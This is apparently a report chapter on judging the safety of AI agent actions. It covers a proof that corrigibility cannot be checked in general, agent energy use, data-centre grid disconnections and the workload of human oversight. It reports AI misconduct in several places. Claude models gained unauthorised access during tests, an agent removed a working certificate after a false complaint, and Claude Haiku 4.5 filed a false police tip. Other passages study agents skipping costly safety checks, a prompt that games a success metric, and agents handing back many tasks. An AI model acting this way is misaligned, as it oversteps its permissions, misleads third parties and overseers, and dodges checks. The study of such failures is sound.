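Zhao and colleagues did not test JANUS, so these findings don't refute it. Their forecasters were general-purpose models, while Xiong and colleagues trained theirs to produce forecasts useful for a safety judgement. The JANUS experiments support part of the criticism. When Xiong and colleagues trained forecasting and judging separately, 25.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.2% when they trained them together. Forecasting seems to help only when something ensures that the forecast affects the decision in the right way.

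In the deleted folder example, the agent's most useful prediction might be that another program could depend on the folder. That would give the agent a reason to search the scheduled jobs before deleting the folder. This helps only if the agent has permission to read those jobs.

### What no checker can decide

Better forecasts can't remove every doubt about the future. Nayebi proves this for corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction and shutdown. If somebody has modified an agent in an unknown way, no program can correctly decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

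Nayebi's proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program will stop or run for ever. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose a perfect safety checker exists.
2. Take any program P, and build an agent that runs P in the background and does nothing else. If P ever stops, the agent commits one violation.
3. The agent will commit a violation exactly when P stops. The safety checker could therefore decide whether P stops, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

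The difficulty lies in ruling a violation out. An observer who waits long enough will see any violation the agent commits, but even after a thousand years of good behavior, P might stop tomorrow and trigger one. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that rely on current proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a judge.

The problem changes if a checker only has to look for violations within a limited number of steps, H. If the agent and its environment involve no chance, the checker can run them for H steps and see whether a violation occurs. If they do involve chance, it can in principle work through every possible outcome of those steps. Nayebi also claims that a fast randomised method can certify that the probability of a violation within H steps is zero. The certificate could also keep the model's internal details and its users' data private.

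The claim about speed seems too strong if it covers every agent. An agent could toss a hundred coins and misbehave only if the result solves a certain logic puzzle. Its probability of misbehaving is zero only if the puzzle has no solution, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can determine this for all such puzzles. A fast test can more realistically show that a risk is low. For example, 3,000 independent test runs without a violation would rule out a risk above 0.1% per run with 95% confidence, but would almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs once in a trillion runs.

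### What the theorem means for ordinary actions

The impossibility result applies to methods that must work for every possible agent, indefinitely. Some individual agents can still be checked. For example, if an agent's only tool reads one public file, an engineer can establish from its permissions that it can't delete anything, without analysing the model.

The result also doesn't rule out guarantees without a time limit. For example, a gate that enforces a safe set keeps the system safe for as long as it runs, whatever program controls the agent. The gate blocks any action that could take the system out of the set, so it doesn't have to determine what the agent would do if left alone. Nayebi likewise suggests restricting the agents in use or accepting statistical guarantees, combined with ways to detect and respond to failures.

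The theorem also gives no reason to prefer assessing the whole system over judging single actions. The imaginary checker fails even with a complete description of the agent and its environment, which is far more than local information. Anyone who wanted a guarantee about every future action of an arbitrary system would face the same limit.

For most ordinary actions, missing facts are a more immediate problem than undecidability. Because a month is a finite period, an engineer could check whether deleting the folder will break a job in that time by copying the server, deleting the folder from the copy and running the scheduled jobs early. But the test would reveal the failure only if the copy included the other team's job.

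## How large the energy and grid effects are

An evaluator who sees only an agent's commands and their results doesn't see how much electricity they use. A safety judgement can usually leave this out if a session uses about as much as a household appliance, but someone has to account for it if data centres together strain the grid that homes and hospitals rely on. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of what one session uses, and recent disturbances on the largest US grid show what can happen when many data centres react at once.

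### From a chat prompt to an agent session

The best-known figures are for chatbots. Google calculated in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds. Sam Altman of OpenAI said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. A thousand watt-hours make one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill.

An agent uses far more energy per prompt, because it calls the model again each time it runs a command or reads a file. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the electricity used in eight weeks of personal work with Claude Code, ending in July 2026. His 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. The central estimate is 170 kWh in total. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, with a plausible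 range of 60 to 290 Wh, and the central figure is roughly 600 times Google's.

Hausfather's median session used about 0.6 kWh, but sessions have no standard length. Couch (2026) estimated in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that a median Claude Code session used 41 Wh. That session had 24 model calls and used about 590,000 tokens, while Hausfather's had more than a hundred calls and used around ten million tokens. Hausfather's session used about 15 times the energy and 17 times the tokens, so the two estimates largely agree on the energy used per token.

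### Turning tokens into electricity

Only about 0.4% of Hausfather's tokens were text that the model wrote. Some 96% were cached tokens, which are parts of the conversation that the model has already processed. With each call, the software sends the model the whole history again. If a session has n steps and each adds k tokens, the model rereads

k + 2k + … + (n − 1)k = kn(n − 1)/2

tokens of old text. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that is almost 5 million tokens reread, compared with 100,000 new ones. To avoid repeating the full calculation, the provider stores its intermediate results and loads them again, which takes much less energy per token.

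AI companies haven't published how much less energy cached tokens use. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for them, and Hausfather assumed that their energy use falls in the same proportion, with 1% and 25% as the extremes. Hausfather then converted tokens into electricity using three published methods. The company Watershed gives energy factors for different types of AI activity, Couch gives a rate for each type of token, and a tool called claude-carbon estimates each model's energy use from its price.

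Couch started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a query with 100,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens uses 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, so Couch assumed that output also takes five times the energy. If a million input tokens use x watt-hours, then

0.1x + 0.00053 × 5x = 40,

which gives x ≈ 390. On the same reasoning, a million output tokens use about 1,950 Wh, a million cached tokens 39 Wh, and a million tokens newly added to the cache 490 Wh.

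At these rates, the cached tokens in Hausfather's totals account for about 120 kWh and the output for 25 kWh. If the rest were new additions to the cache, they account for another 56 kWh, for a total of about 200 kWh. This is close to the central estimate. All three methods gave results between roughly 70 and 330 kWh.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because two of the methods rely on prices, which Couch concedes reflect business strategy as well as energy. But a separate check gave a sensible result. Couch's usage came to about 75 Wh per dollar of tokens. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year implies that running its models takes an average of 85 megawatts (MW), which is consistent with an Epoch AI researcher's independent estimate of more than 80 MW.

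Token counts can also be wrong. Claude Code records the same usage several times for one response, so adding up the lines more than doubles the total. Claude helped with Hausfather's analysis and at first doubled the count because the files were stored twice. Hausfather caught the mistake only because the numbers seemed too high.

### Measuring the hardware

Measuring power directly avoids these conversions. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran an agent on 50 real software problems using a server with two graphics processors. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The average problem took 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kWh), which is about 35 minutes of work at the server's average draw of about 1,400 watts.

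The two graphics processors used 56% of the energy. The ordinary processors used 24%, and most of the rest went to fans and power supply losses. While the agent was running tests or shell commands, the graphics processors were nearly idle but the rest of the server stayed busy. An evaluator who measured only the graphics processors would have recorded 0.46 kWh. The whole-server figure excludes the building's cooling.

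The 0.83 kWh figure does not confirm Hausfather's 0.6 kWh, because the laboratory server handled one request at a time. Commercial servers process many requests together, so the requests share the energy needed to keep the machine running. Luo and colleagues found that their agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as a busy server answering ordinary chat requests.

Their other results show where most of that gap comes from. The same model used 0.92 joules per token on the busy server, 29.8 when it solved mathematics problems one at a time, and 58.4 as an agent. Working on one request at a time accounts for a factor of about 32, and the agent's long history and pauses account for another factor of two. If a busy server could remove the whole factor of 32, the average software problem would take about 26 Wh. The real saving would probably be smaller, because long histories take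 up memory and limit how many requests can share a processor.

### Counting failed attempts

Energy per call can also make an unreliable agent look efficient. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) propose counting the energy of every attempt toward the goal it was meant to achieve. In one of their examples, an agent failed twice and succeeded on its third try, using 487 joules over 21 model calls. Their measure counts all 487 joules, while the average per call is 23 joules and the successful attempt alone used 159.

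Let E be the energy an agent uses on N goals, and let p be the share of goals it achieves. The energy per successful goal is

E/(pN),

which is the average energy per goal divided by the success rate. For example, one model used 3,458 joules per goal and succeeded on 76% of them, so each success took 4,546 joules. Another model used only 1,860 joules per goal and finished every one, but none of its results was correct. Its energy per successful goal is undefined, and counting finished goals would have made it look like the second-best choice of the four models tested.

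The same measure can help decide whether a task needs an agent at all. Suppose an agent uses R times as much energy per goal as a single model call. It uses less energy per success only if

p<sub>agent</sub> > R × p<sub>single</sub>.

If R is 6, the agent can use less energy per success only if the single call fails on more than five-sixths of the goals. Panigrahy and colleagues made 41 comparisons in which both methods succeeded often enough to judge, and in all of them the agent used 1.8 to 51 times as much energy per success. The agent used less in four other comparisons involving an exact calculation, which it passed to a calculator and the single call usually got wrong.

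Adding more agents seems to follow a similar pattern. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries with teams of agents on five software tasks. The teams used 6.4 times as much energy on average, but single queries had the highest average accuracy on four of the tasks. The teams did best on the other task, finding security flaws.

These measurements are more useful for deciding what to count, and they don't show that coding agents waste energy. The models were small, and the agents in Panigrahy and colleagues' tests never checked whether their answers were right, whereas a coding agent does so when it runs tests. A single model call also can't free space on a server, so in the folder example there is nothing to compare the agent with.

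| Item | Narrow boundary | Wider boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Google's median prompt | AI chips only: 0.10 Wh | All the serving equipment: 0.24 Wh |
| Luo and colleagues' average software problem | Graphics processors only: 0.46 kWh | Whole server: 0.83 kWh |
| Panigrahy and colleagues' three-attempt goal | Successful attempt only: 159 joules | All attempts: 487 joules |

Panigrahy and colleagues found the largest discrepancy when they measured only the agent's own program. That measurement captured about 5% of the energy because the model was running in a separate program on the same machine.

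### Average and marginal power

Even when a measurement covers the whole server, an average may not show how much energy one more session adds. Luo and colleagues measured their server at different rates of chat requests. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the increase in power from the row above divided by the increase in tokens.

| Requests per second | Server power (watts) | Tokens per second | Average joules per token | Joules per added token |
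|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 | |
| 4 | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1,354 | 1,449 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

As load rose from four to eight requests per second, an added token took about a tenth of the average energy per token, because the server was already on. By sixteen, the server's output had nearly stopped rising, so further demand would require another server, which uses over a thousand watts even when lightly loaded. Most additional sessions therefore add very little energy use, but an occasional one adds a lot.

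Hausfather calculated carbon emissions using the US average of 341 g of carbon dioxide per kWh, but the power station that responds to extra demand may be cleaner or dirtier than average. That station's emission rate, called the marginal rate, is a better guide to whether to run one more session at a given time, though an agent is unlikely to know it.

### Small for one user

One person's use has a modest effect. Over a year at the same rate, Hausfather's agents would use about 1.1 megawatt-hours, a tenth of what an average US household uses. They would emit about 370 kg of carbon dioxide, which is 2% of an average American's footprint and about half the emissions from one passenger's round-trip flight between San Francisco and New York. At the earlier carbon value of $190 a tonne, this would do about $70 of damage. Hausfather is a much heavier user than most people. He also found that clean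 electricity would cut the emissions by about 90%.

Total demand can still be large. Hausfather's use averages about 125 watts around the clock. A million people with the same habits would draw 125 MW, and 30 million would draw about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the load on the largest US grid on a July morning in 2026.

Better technology lowers the energy used per token. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Hausfather estimates that the same eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kWh on 2020 hardware, instead of 170 kWh. But nobody worked with agents in this way in 2020, and cheaper computing may be one reason people do now.

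Economists call this a rebound, and the case in which total use rises is the Jevons paradox. Let e be the energy per token and Q the number of tokens people use. If Q grows in proportion to e<sup>−ε</sup>, the total is

eQ ∝ e<sup>1−ε</sup>.

ε measures how strongly people's usage rises as efficiency improves. If efficiency doubles, total energy use falls by 29% when ε is 0.5 and doubles when ε is 2.

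Panigrahy and colleagues cite Uber, whose token use grew by 450% in a year while the price it paid per token halved. Its spending on tokens would then have risen to 2.75 times the earlier level. If the lower price caused all of the growth, ε for price would be about 2.5. But agents also became more capable, and Uber might have used many more tokens even at the old price. Hausfather argues that if efficiency gains were going to reduce AI's energy use, they would have done so by now. The continued growth is good evidence that efficiency gains alone haven't contained total energy use, but it doesn't show how much of the growth they caused.

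### Data-centre demand and other people's bills

Forecasts of electricity use vary with what they include. Panigrahy and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030. Hausfather cites estimates that AI data centres will use around 12% of US electricity by then.

Data centres already use a lot of electricity in some places. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, attributes 27% of its record peak load to them (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a joint presentation by Dominion and the regional grid operator, PJM). The record is about 25,200 MW, so their share is roughly 6,800 MW. Much of this power goes to ordinary internet and cloud computing, and the figures do not separate out AI.

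PJM runs the largest grid in the United States. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would be short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning limit. This case assumes that demand keeps growing and supply doesn't keep up, but the growth might prompt companies to build more power stations.

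New demand can also raise the bills of people who don't use AI. Suppose a grid buys 100 units of generating capacity at $10 each. Data centres then need four more units, and the price of every unit rises to $12 because the last power stations needed are expensive. The data centres pay $48, and the existing customers pay $1,200 instead of $1,000 for the same amount of capacity.

Most of that extra $200 goes to the owners of existing power stations, so economists would call it a transfer rather than a new cost to society. It is still a real cost to the households that pay it, and an agent whose operator pays $12 a unit has no information about the other $200. New power lines do add a cost to society because they use up materials and labour. Whether other customers pay for them depends on how regulators divide the bill.

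Those rules are still changing. Analysts quoted in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026) expect the federal regulator's response to affect who bears the risks and costs. Howland's later report, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026), says that by November operators had filed plans on flexible demand, on large customers that bring their own generating capacity and on making costs more transparent.

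A heatwave in July 2026 showed that strain on the grid can increase pollution and the risk of blackouts, as well as financial costs. According to S&P Global, PJM obtained two emergency orders from the Department of Energy. One let power stations exceed the limits in their environmental permits, and PJM estimated that it used about 3,250 MW of generation under that order. The other would have let utilities cut off data centres that had backup generators, as a last resort to avoid blackouts for homes and other customers. The heat was a major cause of the power shortage, so not all the extra pollution can be attributed to data centres.

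### Six voltage dips in 2024

Data centres that stopped using the grid are the clearest case of locally safe behaviour adding up to a problem. A grid operator has to keep supply and demand equal at every moment. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the generators speed up and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

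On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed in Dominion's area. The line's controls cut the power and then tried to restore it, which is the correct response because most such faults clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, and with three attempts at each end of the line, the grid had six faults in 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds.

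During each fault, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres have batteries that take over at once when this happens, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and typically after three within a minute they switch to backup generators and stay on them until a person reconnects them to the grid.

This rule is sensible for a single building. The building's batteries last only a short time, and repeated dips suggest that the grid may be about to fail. Running a generator unnecessarily for a few hours costs little compared with losing the computers or their cooling. An evaluator who considered only the building would have approved the setting.

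At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at once and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them. Operators had to switch off equipment that was holding the voltage up, but NERC judged that neither voltage nor frequency had reached a dangerous level.

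No part failed after the original fault. The line's controls retried on schedule, and the data centres counted the dips correctly. The problem came from the combination of the two, as in Leveson's chemical reactor. If the controls had waited more than a minute between rounds of attempts, the dips would not have met the rule.

### A larger loss in 2026

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a conductor on another high-voltage line in northern Virginia pulled loose. Dominion preliminarily found that badly tightened bolts had caused a joint to overheat. The protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, but 2,970 MW of data-centre demand moved to backup power.

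This time the first data centres to disconnect also triggered a second wave. Their loss pushed up the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage led others to disconnect another 1,099 MW. Early reports put the total at more than 3,000 MW, which Wharton's presentation revised to about 3,800 MW. That figure is slightly less than the sum of the two waves because it is based on the change in total load.

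| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Return of the demand | Most of it after hours | Within 30 minutes |

Dominion lost 22% of its load in about a minute. Sensors recorded the voltage disturbance from Washington to Chicago (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*).

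PJM first reported no effect on reliability. In a fuller account two weeks later, it said there had been no significant effects, but described a high imbalance between supply and demand and large swings in voltage and frequency. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows thirty. The chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid."

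The event was therefore a near miss at most, and it shows that the grid has some capacity to absorb such losses. But the losses are growing. The 2026 loss was two and a half times as large as the 2024 loss, after which NERC had warned that the risk would increase with the amount of demand that could disconnect at once.

In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied designs from site to site, so the sites reacted in the same way. Each building switched to backup power successfully, and its own records would show no problem. Savalia wants data centres to stop using rules that count dips and keep a site off the grid for hours. Savalia also wants utilities to publish how they try to restore power on their lines, so that engineers can design around it.

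### What can be divided among actions

Energy use can be roughly divided among actions, because two agents that each use 0.6 kWh take about twice as much electricity as one. An estimate of an agent's energy use may be wrong by a factor of two, but it is good enough to set a price or to compare the agent with a single model call.

The sudden loss of 3,800 MW can't be divided in the same way. Suppose 100 data centres each use 38 MW, and each spends 1% of the time on backup power. If they switch at unrelated times, on average one is off the grid at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are off together is less than one in a million. If they all react to the same voltage dips, all 3,800 MW is off the grid 1% of the time, even though each site's own record is the same as in the first case.

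For N sites of m megawatts each, which are away from the grid with probability p, the variance of the missing load is

m²Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two sites. The square root of the variance is the typical size of the swings. With no correlation it is about 38 MW in this example, and with perfect correlation it is about 380 MW. An evaluator who inspects one site can measure m and p but not ρ, which is a fact about pairs of sites.

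A price on electricity wouldn't correct this either, because the sites caused trouble by using less of it. Owens (2026) therefore argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that policy has to cover how data centres behave as well as what they cost.

These events are weak evidence about AI agents themselves. Each began when a line broke, and automatic switches then reacted without any agent making a decision. The switches would probably have reacted the same way if the computers had been serving videos. AI is relevant because it adds to the demand behind those switches. The events also suggest what could go wrong if thousands of copies of one agent followed the same cautious rule, such as moving all their work elsewhere at the first sign of trouble.

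### Rules for staying connected

In May 2026 NERC responded with an alert listing seven "essential actions" for grid companies. Existing planning studies had not predicted the losses, according to a draft in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). In the draft, NERC asks planners to collect the settings of data centres' protective equipment and to study at least once a year how much demand could disconnect at the same time. Grid companies had to report what they had done, but the actions were not compulsory. NERC also couldn't impose them on data centres, which were not yet subject to its standards.

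On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write binding standards by the end of the year. NERC had already planned to meet that deadline, but the order made it compulsory, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC directs NERC to submit rules addressing risks* (2026). FERC (2026) also required a plan for further standards by March 2027. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

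The first set of standards mainly covers connecting data centres and collecting information about them. It doesn't include ride-through requirements, which set how severe a voltage dip a data centre must withstand without disconnecting from the grid. PJM expects NERC to add these in 2027. Texas's own ride-through requirements took effect on 1 August 2026.

Once engineers have studied the whole grid to set a ride-through requirement, an inspector can check compliance one site at a time. Savalia points out drawbacks for the site's owner, since some existing equipment can't meet such a requirement and staying connected lets a disturbance reach further into the building.

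Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. An earlier draft set the minimum at 20 MW. Any minimum exempts smaller sites, even though their combined load can be large. For example, eighty sites of 49 MW would together use 3,920 MW, more than the load that left the grid in July 2026, and none would have to comply.

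## How much safety depends on people downstream

An evaluator may approve an AI agent's action only because somebody will review, correct or undo it later. The action's safety then depends on whether that person has the time, which nobody can tell from the command. Similarly, when data centres suddenly dropped off the Virginia grid, operators had to step in to steady it.

This human work is the oversight load. It includes the minute a developer spends reading a permission request and the afternoon another team spends tracing a failed job.

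### A reviewer's working day

Suppose agents take n actions a day and a share r of them need review. Each review takes m minutes, and the reviewers have H minutes between them. Reviewing everything takes nrm minutes. If that exceeds H, some actions go unchecked. As a share of those that needed review, they make up

1 − H/(nrm).

Suppose a company has one reviewer, who works 480 minutes a day. Its agents take 2,000 actions a day, 5% of which need review, and each review takes 4 minutes. The reviewer can finish all 100 reviews in 400 minutes. If the company doubles the number of agents, 200 actions need review each day, but the reviewer has time for only 120. The other 80, or 40%, go through unchecked, even though each action is no riskier than before.

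Suppose 2% of the actions that need review are harmful, and the reviewer catches every harmful one they check. Before the change, no harmful actions got through. Now there are four harmful actions a day, and an average of 1.6 get through. This is an aggregate effect, like the overload on the power line. Even a harmless action sent for review adds to it by using time the reviewer could have spent on a harmful one.

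The reviewer could instead spend 2.4 minutes on each of the 200 requests, and would probably miss more. Or the software could hold every action until someone has reviewed it. The queue would then grow by 80 requests a day, and after 20 working days a new request would wait more than 13 working days. If the review comes after the action, a delay that long could exceed the fourteen days that the server in the folder example keeps deleted files.

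Requests can wait a long time even when the reviewer has enough time to handle them all. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the average time from request to decision is m/(1 − ρ), where m is the average review time and ρ = nrm/H is the fraction of the time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 4 minutes, the average time to a decision is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy five-sixths of the time, 80 minutes at 95% and 400 minutes at 99%.

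Repairs add to the load. If a share w of actions need repair and each repair takes f minutes, the total is n(rm + wf) minutes. Suppose one action in a thousand goes wrong and takes three hours to trace and fix. With 2,000 actions a day, repairs take 360 minutes, almost as much as the reviews. But people outside the reviewing team often do the repairs, so the company may not count that time.

A tired reviewer may also approve requests without reading them. When 98% of requests are harmless, a company can't tell from a high approval rate whether a reviewer is careful. It could find out by slipping in requests it knows to be harmful and counting how many the reviewer approves.

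### Agents that hand the work back

Safety methods often return a decision to a person, but their scores seldom include that person's time. In Waghmare and Sufi's replays, 651 of the 770 harmless runs would have paused for approval at least once. At one minute per run, those approvals would take almost 11 hours.

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested whether agents are safer if they can quit a task. They ran 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, health records and door locks. The users meant no harm, but their requests left out something important. The strictest instructions required an agent to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information. Another language model scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

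| Model | Safety, normal → told to quit when unsure | Helpfulness, normal → told to quit when unsure | Tasks handed back, of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 11 |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues call this trade-off highly favourable, and suggest that the agents mostly gave up on tasks they would have got wrong. But Claude 4 Sonnet handed back six times as many tasks as GPT-5, although their safety scores were similar. If a person needs ten minutes to deal with each task, that is about 17 hours of work for Claude 4 Sonnet and 3 for GPT-5.

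The testers designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so agents would probably quit less often in ordinary work. Handing a task back can also save time overall. If asking a question takes a person m minutes and a mistake would take f minutes to repair, the question is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds m/f. For a two-minute question and a three-hour repair, the threshold is about 1.1%, so an agent that isn't sure who uses an old folder should usually ask.

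### Using AI to review AI

A company can reduce the load on human reviewers by having a model do the first review. Anthropic did this on a large scale after finding that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then widened the search to roughly 481 million. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would need about 85 years of full-time work.

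The wider search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. But the first search had missed one from January 2026 because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and faster review would not have fixed that omission. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

The incidents also began with a failure of human oversight. In each test, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Its local information was false, and an evaluator who relied on it would have misjudged Claude's actions too.

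### Twice as many papers

Academic reviewers have the same problem, although their extra work comes from authors using AI, not from agents acting alone. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, its public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. If total reviewing time stayed the same, each paper would get slightly less than half as much time as before.

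The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. This is the committee's explanation for the extra submissions, not a measured cause. A count can't show how many of those papers people would have written without AI.

The committee's experimental rules affect different parts of the model. Limiting each author to five submissions holds down n. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work, so it is harder to submit a paper that none of its authors understands. Reviewers may use AI, which could reduce m.

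For STOC 2026, the *Experimental Program* had already offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini, so that they could find technical mistakes before submitting. This could spare reviewers some work, but it might also encourage people to submit more papers.

### Paying to protect someone else

Agents could do more of the checking, but the checks may use one team's resources to benefit another. An agent that searches the other team's scheduled jobs uses the developer's tokens to protect that team. When effort benefits somebody else and nobody can easily observe it, whoever is responsible for it may be tempted to skimp, which economists call moral hazard.

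*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a text game to study this. Each of two agents has to choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one and post a warning. Checking deducts k from the score and means giving up a small task worth 0.35. If both agents check and heed the warnings, each episode scores 0.65 − k. If both do their own tasks instead, it scores 0.35. Checking is therefore better for the pair when k is below 0.30.

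GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 98.9% of cases when the penalty for checking (k) was 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 100% of cases with no penalty and 13.3% at 0.40. Stopping at 0.40 was reasonable because the penalty exceeded the benefit of checking. Fable 5 stopped much too early. It checked in 55.6% of cases with no penalty and 5.6% at 0.15, and the pair never succeeded at any penalty level.

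A second experiment separated the agent's own interest from the pair's. A scripted partner ensured that a check would always lead to success, worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of this. Checking then paid off for the agent only if

α > 0.35 + k.

With k = 0.10 and α = 0.40, the agent would lose 0.05 by checking, while the pair would gain 0.55. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when it would lose 0.05 and always checked when it would gain 0.05. Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of all cases where checking left it worse off, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both models understood the payoffs perfectly. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

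Fable 5 was the least willing of these three to check in one experiment and the most willing in the other, so its behaviour seems to depend heavily on how the choice is presented. Real agents seldom receive such explicit payoffs, but a company that rewards agents for finishing quickly and using few tokens creates a similar incentive to skip checks that protect other people.

A good result also doesn't prove that anyone checked. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to another model, Muse Spark 1.1. The pair's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while checking fell from 51.1% of cases to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these games was always the one that looked most valuable, and the improved instructions relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the unsafe option was the one that looked least valuable. Someone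 who saw only the first results would have concluded that the agents no longer needed to check.

### Corrections that damage correct work

People downstream can also be wrong, and an agent that accepts a mistaken complaint may break something that works. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, describe a manager who blamed an error on a website's security certificate, which browsers need for a secure connection, and asked an agent to fix the problem. The certificate was correctly installed. The agent found that no replacement was available and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway and caused an outage.

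Mao and colleagues built 365 tasks of this kind. In each, the agent starts from correct work, which it has either just finished and tested or taken over from an earlier session. The agent then receives a false claim, in a message or a file, that this work caused a problem. The agent's files contain the reasons for the original work, but the facts that would refute the claim are somewhere it can't look, such as a certificate provider's dashboard. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

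The harm score is the fraction of later events that fail when they are replayed after the agent's action. In the certificate case, these events were a program's 60 attempts to connect to the site. All of them succeeded with the certificate in place, and all failed once the agent had removed it.

Of the 14 models tested, MiniMax-M2.7 damaged correct work most often, in 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it, while stronger ones often found the evidence in favour of the original work but damaged it anyway. Agents also did more damage to work they had just completed than to inherited work with saved evidence. Accusations were especially risky when they came with a claim of authority or through misleading project files.

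These cases complicate the argument about local information. The agent lacked the decisive fact but still knew enough to choose a safe action, because it could keep the work and ask a question without knowing who was right. Asking does make more work for human overseers, since a person then has to find the evidence.

Placing a gate around the agent to respond to warning signs during the run reduced the damage by 74%. This figure covers only false accusations, and a useful gate would also have to let agents fix real mistakes. False complaints could also cause errors in methods that learn from reported harm. Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty, for example, would make the agent more cautious after harm it hadn't caused.

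### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the cases.

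Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police also said that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

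Claude had enough local information to avoid this without predicting anything, but used it badly. It had invented the task itself, so it had no real information about a murder, and the page made clear what the form was for.

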